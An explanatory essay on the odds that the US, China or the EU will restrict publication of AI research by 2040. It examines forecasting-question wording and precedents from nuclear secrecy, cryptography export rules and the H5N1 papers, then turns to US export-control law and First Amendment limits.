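# Will the US, China or the EU regulate the publication of AI research by 2040, and how much does lobbying change the odds?

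## The forecasting question and what would count as a yes

A government regulates the publication of AI research when it uses its power to decide whether, when or in what form findings may become public. Any such act is a publication restriction. Most AI research faces no restriction. Researchers post a paper on an open server, often with the code and sometimes with the trained model, and anyone can read it, copy it and build on it. A government might restrict publication because a finding that helps a student can also help a rival army or a criminal. It might also choose not to, because open publication lets researchers catch each other's errors and lets a country's companies and universities learn from work done elsewhere.

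In 2023 a group of forecasters turned the prospect of such restrictions into questions with dates. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation in the US, had commissioned a list of questions whose answers would give it better models of how AI might develop. David Mathers, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, a research consultancy, drew up the first version, and the forecaster Nuño Sempere completed it. It came out on 6 December 2023 as the "Long list of AI questions" on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Sempere (2023), in *AI safety forecasting questions*, put the same questions on his own site. Among several hundred of them, four concern the publication of research:

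- the chance, for each of the years 2025, 2030, 2035 and 2040, that the US government, the Chinese government or the EU will by then "attempt to regulate what AI research can be published" (the attempt question);
- whether, by 2028, 2035 or 2040, the US, the EU or China will have adopted "a policy designed to ban the publication of dangerous AI research" (the ban question);
- how much the chance that the US or the EU "implements such a policy by 2035" rises for every $15 million spent on lobbying them to do so;
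- how much that same chance rises for every $15 million spent on "building support for such a policy among AI experts".

Neither of the two questions about money covers China. Both are also about the ban, so they can't show how much lobbying would change the answer to the looser question about an attempt.

The list rates the attempt and ban questions two stars out of three for importance, and the money questions one. It marks some questions as suited to a forecasting tournament, but none of these four. That is weaker evidence than it may seem that the four were considered unanswerable, because the list sorts only its three-star questions by method. The money questions did raise doubts as a type. Sempere commented on a similar one, about lobbying AI companies to publish lists of warning signs, that it would work better as research on the history of lobbying. The money questions are hard to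 resolve because no one can observe what happens both with and without the extra $15 million.

The original wording uses slashes to combine many forecasts in one question. Three authorities and four dates make twelve probabilities for the attempt question, and three authorities and three dates make nine for the ban. For any one authority, the chance cannot fall as the date moves later. A government that adopts a ban has also attempted to regulate, so for the same authority and year the chance of a ban cannot exceed the chance of an attempt. The probability also depends on whether a forecaster means one named government or any of the three. If, for illustration, each had a 20% chance of acting by some date and they decided independently, the chance that at least one acts would be 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, or about 49%. Governments watch their rivals, and if action by one made action by the others more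 likely while each one's overall chance stayed at 20%, the 49% would fall towards 20%.

### How a question gets its answer

Resolving a forecasting question means declaring its answer once the facts are in. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores probability forecasts, has the most explicit rules for this. Its administrators can resolve a yes-or-no question as yes or no, call it ambiguous if what happened is unclear, or annul it if the facts are clear but the question didn't provide for them. They follow the written resolution criteria, which the platform describes as "akin to a legal contract", rather than the question writer's intent or the background text.

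Loose wording can make this question hard to resolve. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a bet that Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris made in 2016 on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sells" and "restaurant" covered, and an arbiter had to settle it. A bet on what three governments will do over seventeen years leaves more room for argument.

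Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a test devised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant who looked into the future could say definitely whether the thing happened. The attempt question fails because the list has no criteria for what counts as an attempt. The list also doesn't assign the question to a "resolution council", the panel of judges that decides many of its vaguer questions. Metaculus did build a series on the list, *Future of AI*, which opened on 31 January 2024 and has 69 questions. Will Aldred developed a subset of the list for the platform, according to *Metaculus launches Future of AI series based on research*. There are still few direct forecasts of the publication questions.

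Each main word in the attempt question can change the answer.

"Attempt" sets a low bar. A ministry that drafts a rule and then drops it has attempted to regulate, and so has one whose rule a court strikes down. It is less clear whether unofficial pressure, such as a quiet phone call, counts. Another question on the list covers whether the Chinese government will ban large training runs "officially or unofficially", but this one doesn't include that phrase. A bill from a single member of Congress is an attempt by that member, not yet by the US government. Separate questions elsewhere cover California and individual European governments, which suggests that this one refers to the federal government and the EU itself.

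"Regulate" can mean to command or only to influence. If an agency funds research on the condition that the agency approves the paper, it is only influencing publication, since the researcher can turn down the money. A law that forces companies to publish their safety tests also literally regulates what they publish, but it is not a publication restriction because it requires disclosure without limiting what companies may publish.

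"Research" could mean research about AI, such as a new training method, or research done with AI, such as a chemist designing a toxin with a model's help. A rule against publishing the toxin would be a rule about chemistry. It also matters whose research it is. Armies routinely keep their own AI work secret, and if that counted, the answer would already be yes.

Most of the law depends on whether research has been published. Export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge out of a country, commonly have a public-domain exemption for information that is already published. They may therefore forbid an engineer from sending a design privately to a colleague abroad, but allow the same engineer to post it publicly. Such a law restricts the movement of research but may not regulate its publication.

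It is also unclear whether older rules should count. Metaculus treats a question about a nuclear detonation in a Japanese city as plainly about the next one, not those of 1945. But its administrators resolved a question about a future Facebook feature as ambiguous after it emerged that Facebook had already introduced the feature. Either approach could apply to the attempt question. A government that still applies an old licensing law to new AI research is trying to control what is published, and it would be odd to answer no merely because the law predates December 2023. That reasoning doesn't extend to an old law that nobody applies to AI research.

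### Papers, code, weights and access

AI developers release papers, code, model weights and access to models, and a government can restrict any one of these without restricting the others. A paper describes a method and its results. Code is the program that carries out the method. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model without the developer's permission. Access lets outsiders send requests to a model while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

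Outsiders gain much more from some kinds of release than from others. A reader of a paper may still need months of work and a great deal of computing power to reproduce the result, while someone with the model's weights needs neither. Papers, programs and weights are nearly impossible to recall once copies have spread, but a developer can cut off access to a model it hosts in an afternoon. A government worried about misuse may therefore care much more about weights than about papers, while one worried about a rival's progress may care about the method in the paper.

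The list has separate questions on whether the US, China or the EU would ban the open release of models above some threshold of capability, and on what share of leading companies would offer their large models only through controlled access. A rule on weights or access alone is therefore not a yes to the attempt question, even if it reveals something about a government's attitude. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes a current example. US officials alleged in July 2026 that Chinese developers had used distillation, which is training a new model on the output of an existing one, to copy American systems. Advocates warned that treating this as theft of intellectual property could lead to de facto restrictions on models with open weights, including models that their makers had developed independently. Such restrictions could keep a model off the market without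 affecting the publication of research.

A rule that lets researchers publish a paper but not its code counts as a publication restriction. Code is often the only complete statement of what they did, so such a rule still limits the form in which they can publish their findings.

### From a request to a criminal ban

Restrictions on findings run from the mild to the severe, and the useful measure is how much choice the researcher keeps.

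| Form | What the government does | What refusal costs the researcher | Broad reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | An official asks authors or a journal to hold back a finding | Nothing in law | Yes | No |
| Funding condition | An agency pays for work on terms that limit its release | The grant | Yes | No |
| Voluntary review | An authority invites authors to show it their findings before they publish | Nothing in law | Yes | No |
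| Export licence | A law requires a licence to send listed knowledge abroad | Legal penalties | Yes | Only if publishing itself needs the licence |
| Compulsory prepublication review | A law obliges authors to submit findings before they publish | Legal penalties | Yes | Yes, if the authority can refuse |
| Classification | A government declares a private researcher's findings secret | Prosecution | Yes | Yes |
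| Criminal ban | A law makes it an offence to publish findings of a stated kind | Prosecution | Yes | Yes |

On the broad reading, the answer to the attempt question is yes if a government makes any official attempt to control what AI research is released, including through requests, funding conditions or licence rules. On the strict reading, the answer is yes only if a binding rule forbids publishing AI research that is neither government-owned nor already classified, or requires permission to publish it.

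Export licensing, in the middle of the table, can count as either a yes or a no. The strict answer is yes if the law treats posting a paper online as an export that needs a licence. It is no if the law exempts whatever researchers make public, because they can then avoid the licence by publishing. Compulsory review can also go either way. If researchers must send the authority a copy but it has no power to stop or delay the paper, they don't need its permission, so the strict answer is no.

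The rows are ordered by legal force, which is not always practical force. A laboratory may find it harder to refuse a request from the ministry that grants its operating permits than to avoid a licence rule full of exemptions. The strict reading doesn't count such pressure, and the broad reading counts it only if someone finds out. The attempt question is therefore biased towards no, because officials need not announce a request, researchers who comply may never mention it, and a resolver who finds no evidence of one will tend to answer no even if one was made.

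Asking the question in two versions, one broad and one strict, is a compromise. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) writes that forecasters can either leave a vague term loose and accept that people are answering slightly different questions, or spend a great deal of effort defining it. His colleague Yagudin knew of at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI". Forecasters can also ask several overlapping questions and read the answers together, though Sempere warns that this takes more resources and can be dull. The Metaculus guidelines give much the same advice for questions that fail the clairvoyant's test. For publication restrictions, the broad and strict versions are mostly enough, provided nobody quotes the probability of one as if it applied to the other. For example, "Government to regulate AI research" would be a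 misleading headline for a 90% chance that some official will ask some author to cut a paragraph. Metaculus's checklist for approving questions has moderators check whether the headline claims more or less than the criteria beneath it.

The dates also need a convention, because "by 2030" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. Some questions on the list name 1 January and others the end of the year. The end of the year is the natural choice, so "by 2030" runs to 31 December 2030. The first of the four dates for the attempt question, 2025, has therefore passed, and the answer for each government is now on record.

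A hypothetical case shows how much the readings can differ. In May 2029, a university group finds a cheap way to train a model that breaks into computer networks, and writes a paper about it. A government security agency asks the group to leave out the training recipe, and the group agrees. This counts as a yes for that government for 2030, 2035 and 2040 on the broad reading, but not on the strict one, because the group could have refused and published the full paper.

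The agency could go further and propose a rule in November 2030 that requires a permit to publish such a method. If the rule takes effect in March 2031, the strict answer is still no for 2030, because a proposal isn't binding, but it is yes for 2035 and 2040. If the rule instead required a permit only to send the method privately to certain countries, and let researchers post it publicly without one, the strict answer would be no for every date. If the agency had never restricted the paper and had banned only uploading the trained weights, the answer would be no on both readings.

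## How governments restricted publication in nuclear physics, cryptography and biology

In nuclear physics, cryptography (the science of making codes) and biology, the US government has tried nearly every form of restriction on publication, from an informal request to a criminal ban. In all three fields, scientists outside government found something that might help an enemy, and either published it or were about to.

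### Nuclear physics

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough neutrons to split other nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about such a reaction since 1933 and persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. He now wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on fission.

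*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses letters, telegrams and interviews to reconstruct physicists' attempt to keep fission research secret. Under the plan, authors would still send their papers to journals, which would record who had made each discovery first but delay printing. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would share manuscripts privately. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused in April 1939. They doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and feared losing the credit and the money to develop nuclear power. They also thought copies would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. On 22 April the journal *Nature* published their estimate that each split of a uranium nucleus released between three and four neutrons. The paper led scientists in Britain and Germany to warn their governments, and official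 nuclear research began in both countries.

Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to organise secrecy, but at its April 1940 meeting an admiral only suggested that physicists censor themselves. That June, as German troops overran France, the physicist Gregory Breit asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official account of the bomb project, Breit circulated the papers to a subcommittee of the National Research Council, a scientific body, and then told the editors whether to publish. Editors and authors complied, though no law required them to. The arrangement was still nominally in force in June 1945.

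Whether this was a government restriction is debatable. Weart writes that physicists ran the scheme "with no government participation", but Smyth lists Lyman Briggs, who directed the government's Bureau of Standards and chaired the uranium committee, as a member of the subcommittee. Anyone could have refused to take part, so the scheme doesn't count if a restriction has to be compulsory, but it arguably does if government involvement is enough, given the admiral's suggestion and Briggs's seat.

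Withholding a result may have made a difference in nuclear physics. In spring 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to keep the figure secret. German scientists measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That would have required the Germans to trust an American figure over their own, but the episode is still the best evidence from the three fields that withholding a single result can matter.

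The first clear official act also relied on voluntary compliance. From 1943, the wartime Office of Censorship screened American periodicals for details about atomic energy and "atom smashing". Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* explains that the office had no legal power to make them comply.

Binding secrecy came after the war, with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Richard Hewlett recounts the history of the Act's information rules in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The Senate committee that drafted the bill began with free dissemination as its main principle. It then gave up trying to separate "basic scientific" from "related technical" information, and renamed the section "Control of Information". Some House members proposed the death penalty for disclosing secrets with intent to injure the US. The bill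 survived one crucial vote in the House by nine votes.

The Act created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material that fuels them, or using that material to generate power, except what the authorities clear for release. Restricted Data is secret as soon as it exists, whereas other information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, so the rule is known as "born secret" or "born classified".

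Congress left some doubt about whether this applied to private citizens who worked out the data on their own. The Attorney General wrote in 1947 that there was considerable indication Congress had meant it to, but that applying the rule to them was "not lacking in difficulties". The question hardly arose at first, because almost everyone who handled such data worked under a government contract or access agreement. A new Act in 1954 gave private companies access to some Restricted Data on the government's terms and left the information rules essentially unchanged. Around 1960, American companies became interested in gas centrifuges, which might enrich uranium for bombs in small plants that would be easy to hide. By 1964 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff had drafted a regulation on the basis that the definition of Restricted Data covers information from anyone, including people who had never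 taken part in a government project.

In 1979 the government invoked the rule against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that Morland had combined scattered facts into a description that no one had published before, and that the combination was Restricted Data. It didn't argue that he had used classified documents. The magazine replied that any diligent reader could find the same facts, and that the Act was too broad to be constitutional. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily barred publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction later that month. He acknowledged the seriousness of such an order, but wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear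 annihilation for us all", as quoted in *U.S. v. The Progressive*.

According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the ban lasted six months and nineteen days. It ended because others published the information in September, which left nothing to protect. The government dropped the case and the magazine ran the article, so no higher court ruled on whether the born-secret rule can bind a private author.

The Department of Energy told Congress that the Act had been an effective legal tool because judges had enforced it both in this case and against a student newspaper publisher in Berkeley. Representative Paul McCloskey answered that "it didn't suppress the information". The injunctions delayed two law-abiding publishers but couldn't stop people the government hadn't sued. By suing, the government also confirmed that Morland's description was broadly correct. But the Restricted Data provisions, which Congress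 first passed eighty years ago, are still in the US Code's *Control of Information* subchapter.

### Cryptography

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Until the 1970s it had cryptography largely to itself, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line, and other academics soon built on it.

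According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the NSA worried that open research might lead foreign governments to adopt codes it couldn't break, or show them that their existing codes were weak and needed replacing. Open research might also expose American codes, which stay in service for a long time. Some equipment in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing codes meant to last until 2030.

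The National Security Agency (NSA) had no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for cryptography. In April 1977 two of its officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much university research, and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all work on cryptography. The NSF had already checked and found no directive that covered research. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the visitors said they "would have to get a law passed". Over the next few years officials relied on existing patent and export law, research grants and persuasion.

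The most famous warning may not have been official. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, warning that cryptography talks at its upcoming symposium could expose the society and its authors to prosecution under arms-export law. Meyer wrote as an IEEE member and gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the NSA. The IEEE went ahead, and the government took no action. A Senate committee later found that he had written on his own initiative. If so, the letter was not an attempt to regulate, even on the broad reading. But it did lead faculty advisers to present some graduate students' papers, so that the presenters would have their universities' legal backing.

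The arms-export rules were a weaker legal threat to cryptographers than they seemed. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required permission to disclose cryptographic ideas developed in the private sector, but the rules stayed in place. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, agrees with the lawyers but notes that their memo was not binding.

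The government imposed its first binding restrictions on the new research through patent law. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 requires the Patent Office to order an inventor to keep an invention secret if the head of a defence agency believes disclosure would harm national security. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied to patent an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office wrote to tell him that he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed its principles to anyone but federal agents. The letter gave no justification, time limit or route of appeal. A group of inventors in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler.

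Both orders caused a public outcry. The government withdrew Davida's in June 1978 and the other in October. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called Davida's order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in print. His reviewers had disagreed about the other order, and he had approved it himself on the principle that in doubtful cases the agency should "err on the side of national security".

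These orders count as regulation of publication even on the strict reading of the question. The government issued them under a law that was already 27 years old. Researchers who didn't want a patent could avoid the law by publishing first, as Inman himself pointed out.

Secrecy orders were also far more common than the two disputes suggest. The number in force rose from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, then stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for twenty years. These figures cover every technology and include inventions by government staff and contractors. By 1980 no court had reviewed whether an order was appropriate. In cryptography, though, the NSA cut its list to seven orders, six of them on inventions more than forty years old.

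The US government also put pressure on researchers through their grants. In 1980 the NSA told the NSF that work proposed by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two prominent cryptographers, would probably harm national security if they published the results. The NSA offered to pay for the work instead. Adleman said he wouldn't take the agency's money because he feared it might later classify his results. The NSF funded him, but required him to submit potentially classifiable results before publication and wait up to sixty days for a decision. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rivest worked, objected to this wording and negotiated a milder version for his grant.

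In 1978 Inman said he would like more general powers, like those in the Atomic Energy Act. At his request the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. The group considered compulsory review of all papers on cryptography and rejected it, partly because its members couldn't judge how much secrecy was needed. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary system instead. Authors would send the NSA their manuscripts when they sent them to a journal, and the agency could suggest cuts or delays. Authors who disagreed could go to a panel of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. They could also ignore the advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared that voluntary review would be a first step towards compulsory review.

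Accounts of the results conflict. Wallerstein reports that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way and objected to only two, and that it settled both cases with the authors. Pierce says the system failed, and quotes a description of it as "all but officially ignored". Wallerstein's count is more informative, because the field published fewer than 100 papers a year, which makes 46 a substantial share. But the count doesn't show whether the most sensitive papers were included, and the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" could slip through.

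Wallerstein also explains why the system would be hard to copy. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and few of their papers posed a problem. A single agency had the expertise to judge their work. AI research has far more authors and papers, and its uses are much too varied for one agency to know them all.

In the 1990s the dispute moved from papers to code. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it as a paper or as source code (the human-readable text of a program), and later asked the same about written instructions. The department answered that Snuffle was a munition and that exporting any of the three would require a licence. Bernstein sued in 1995.

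By the time his case reached the appeals court, the rules generally exempted a printed book of encryption code but required a licence for the same code on a floppy disk. Posting the code on the internet counted as an export if foreigners could access it. Officials had ninety days to decide on a licence application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal.

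In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a license for it was therefore a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before publication, and lacked the safeguards that the Constitution requires. The government argued that code is different because it can control a machine. The majority replied that if speech lost protection for having any function at all, officials could censor almost anything once computers respond to spoken commands.

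This ruling is no longer binding, although people often cite it as if it had settled the matter. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Bernstein recounts on cr.yp.to that before the rehearing could take place, the government added a large exception to its rules, and the case went back to the lower court. McCullagh (2003) reports that the judge dismissed the case after the government said it would no longer try to enforce parts of the regulations.

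A firmer result came from a parallel case brought by Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor whose course on computers and the law included encryption. He sued in August 1996 and lost in July 1998, when a judge found source code more functional than expressive. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000, according to the ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous*. In *Junger v. Daley*, it held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back because the rules had changed. It didn't decide whether the government's security reasons could justify a licence requirement. The government thus loosened the restrictions on code itself while it was facing defeat in court, and no final judgment forbids it from reimposing them.

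### Biology

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The natural virus rarely passes between people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The work raised fears that someone could use the methods to start a pandemic, either deliberately or through a laboratory accident.

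The US government had helped fund both studies but had no rule that let it block their publication. It consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December 2011, within months of the papers' submission, the board recommended that the teams publish their conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The health department then asked the researchers and journals to follow this recommendation. The journals held the papers while officials looked for a way to give the full details to scientists who needed them.

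Many flu researchers objected that laboratories watching for dangerous mutations needed the data. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. The revisions had clarified the risks, and officials had found no practical way to share the details with only some scientists. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had separately required an export licence for it. The request to withhold details had delayed the findings by about six months.

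The more lasting effect was on the terms of funding. In March 2012 the US government introduced a policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning work that could do serious harm if misused. Agencies had to review federally funded projects that involved any of a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and could request voluntary cuts to publications if other precautions were not enough. In May 2024 the White House science office issued a broader replacement, under which institutions are to identify risky projects and agree plans to reduce the danger, which can cover how researchers communicate their results.

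The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, requiring officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. They missed that September 2025 deadline. The order also required them to suspend federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which makes pathogens more harmful or easier to spread, at least until the new policy was complete. It also called for a strategy on research without federal money. These measures mostly limit which experiments scientists may do with public funds. The US rules of 2012 to 2025 went no further on publication than a condition on funding, which counts as regulation only on the broad reading.

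### What the precedents support

The table below shows the time from when the alarming finding appeared to the first clear official act, even if that act was only a request.

| Field | Trigger | Years from trigger to first official act | Strongest form reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear physics | Discovery of fission, January 1939 | About 4 (voluntary press censorship, 1943) | Criminal ban on disclosing Restricted Data, from 1946 | Still law, but the 1979 injunctions failed to keep the information secret |
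| Cryptography | Publication of Diffie and Hellman's method, 1976 | About 1.5 (secrecy order on Davida, 1978) | Secrecy orders on private inventions, backed by prison terms | Both disputed orders withdrawn within months; licence rules for code loosened in 2000 |
| Biology | H5N1 papers, 2011 | Under 1 (request to cut details, December 2011) | Funding conditions | Papers published in full in 2012; oversight of funded research continued |

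Governments can evidently restrict publication quickly, especially if they only make a request or already have a suitable law. New legislation took longer. The Atomic Energy Act came more than seven years after the discovery of fission, and neither cryptography nor biology got an equivalent. The born-secret rule has lasted in nuclear physics, where the government long controlled the laboratories, the materials and most of the contracts. Restrictions on people who needed none of these, such as Morland, Davida and Bernstein, were much less durable. AI is more like cryptography in this respect, because private companies do most of the leading work.

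The delay before the first official act depends on the starting event. For biology, the count could start in 2001, when Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. The first official act would then be in 2005, when the US health department asked a journal not to publish an analysis of how terrorists could poison the milk supply. The journal published it after a short delay. Counted this way, the government took about four years to act instead of a few months.

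The table has only three cases, all included because something happened, so it can't show how often alarm leads to restriction. The cases are mostly American. The exceptions are Britain's secret patent, which Szilard requested, and the Dutch export licence. None of the cases shows how China's government would behave.

In other fields, alarm did not lead governments to restrict publication. In 1974 biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different species. The US issued safety rules in 1976, but they applied to the experiments, not to papers about them. Around 2000 many people feared that nanotechnology would produce machines that copy themselves, yet the US did not require permission to publish on it. In 2018 a journal published a method for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by post, despite objections from biosecurity experts. An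 estimate of how often governments restrict publication per year will be too high if it leaves out cases like these.

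## The United States: legal powers, constitutional limits and the actions of 2026

No US statute deals specifically with the publication of AI research. To restrict it, the government would have to pass one or apply a law that Congress wrote for another subject, such as machine tools, patents or sanctions. So far, it has extended export control law furthest towards AI.

### Export controls on technical knowledge

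The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover civilian products with military uses. They apply to goods, software and "technology", which means the information needed to develop, make or use a product. Sharing a design file or having a conversation may therefore need a licence, as exporting a machine would. Most AI methods aren't named on the control list, but unlisted technology still needs a licence for some destinations and purposes, such as an embargoed country or a foreign weapons programme.

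Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If exporting a method to China requires a licence, a Californian company needs that licence before it shows the method to a Chinese engineer in its own office. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens, permanent residents or "protected individuals", a group that includes refugees. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists universities and high-technology research institutes among the typical users of deemed export licences.

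Publication lifts these requirements. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as current in August 2026, excludes unclassified technology and software from the EAR once the public can obtain them without restrictions on sharing them further. Making them available on an open website, in a library or at a conference that anyone interested may attend is enough. The exemption also lets an author send a manuscript, with its algorithms and data, to a co-author, editor or reviewer abroad, provided the author intends it to become public if accepted.

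A second exemption covers research that has not yet been written up. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* applies to work in science, engineering and mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, as long as they intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons. A company that keeps a result secret loses this exemption. The leading AI companies' secret training methods are therefore subject to the EAR, but would not be if the companies posted them online.

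Research that its authors voluntarily submit for government review keeps the exemption if they release it in line with the outcome. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tells its staff more bluntly that the exemption applies only if the project has accepted no sponsor's right to approve publication and no limit on the nationality of its members. A laboratory that lets an agency vet its papers may therefore need export licences to discuss the unpublished work with its own foreign staff.

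The public-domain exemption has two exceptions of its own, and they are the likeliest models for a rule on AI.

The first is for encryption software, which can remain under the EAR even after publication. BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* frees published source code, but if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", the publisher must email its location, or a copy, to BIS and to the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator, an official at the NSA. The NSA therefore already learns of unusual encryption code when it appears, but has no chance to stop its publication. BIS says it controls encryption software because the software can encrypt information, "and not because of any informational or theoretical value". This wording dates from the litigation of the 1990s and is meant to persuade a judge that the government is regulating a tool rather than ideas.

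The second exception, which BIS added in 2020, is stricter. It covers files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame or receiver. These files stay under the EAR even after someone posts them online, so anyone who wants to post one needs a licence or an applicable licence exception. The category doesn't include drawings or manuals that a person can read and follow.

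BIS could add a third exception, for AI, by amending the same section, and could do so quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts it from the usual duty to take public comments before making a rule. Model weights closely resemble the gun files, because they are ready to load into a computer and of no use to a human reader. Training code resembles them less, because engineers read it as well as run it, and a paper hardly resembles them at all. To make authors get a licence before they post a paper, BIS would have to abandon the distinction between function and information that it has relied on since the 1990s, and go against the Justice Department's 1978 opinion on cryptographers' ideas.

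### Secrecy orders, classification, grants and sanctions

The Invention Secrecy Act, which the government used against private cryptographers in 1978, could cover AI without amendment. Secrecy orders last a year and are renewable. But a company can avoid the Act by keeping a training method as a trade secret or by posting it before applying for a patent, and much of the important work in AI takes one of these routes.

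Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. They can't classify a company's paper unless it meets one of these conditions. The order also bars them from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. The born-secret rule in the Atomic Energy Act has no ownership requirement, but it would apply to an AI paper only if the paper contained nuclear data.

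Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat that Act as a precedent for a law that would let agencies classify AI research done outside government. They conclude that Congress would have to pass such a law, because courts now expect it to decide questions of major economic and political importance itself. This matters less for export control, where Congress has already given the executive wide authority over technology.

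Grants and contracts give the government more power to restrict publication. The main protection for universities is National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985. Under the directive, the products of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the agency is supposed to classify the research. Otherwise, it may not restrict how researchers report their work unless a statute provides for that. The directive is presidential policy, so a president could revoke it without Congress's approval.

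It also protects only fundamental research. A standard clause in many Defense Department contracts has long forbidden contractors to release unclassified information about the work without the contracting officer's written approval. The clause exempts fundamental research and information that is already public, but applied AI work under such a contract can need permission to be published.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. But Congress exempted "information or informational materials" in 1988 and broadened the exemption in 1994, so the president may not use the Act to stop the import or export of publications in any format. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, a video app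 with a Chinese owner.

The exemption leaves out materials that certain export laws control, and the Treasury Department, which administers sanctions, has long read it as covering only finished works. In 2003 the department told the IEEE, the engineering society that Joseph Meyer had warned in 1977, that it would need a licence to edit papers by authors in Iran. The department backed down in 2004, after publishers and scientific societies objected. For about a year, it had restricted the form in which a journal could publish ordinary engineering research, without finding that the research was dangerous.

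### What the First Amendment allows

The Constitution's guarantee of free speech is the main obstacle to a strict US rule. It makes punishing someone after publication difficult, and an order that stops publication in advance, called a prior restraint, is even harder to defend. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court treated preventing such orders as the chief purpose of press freedom. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The test lawyers now use comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in that case: disclosure must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

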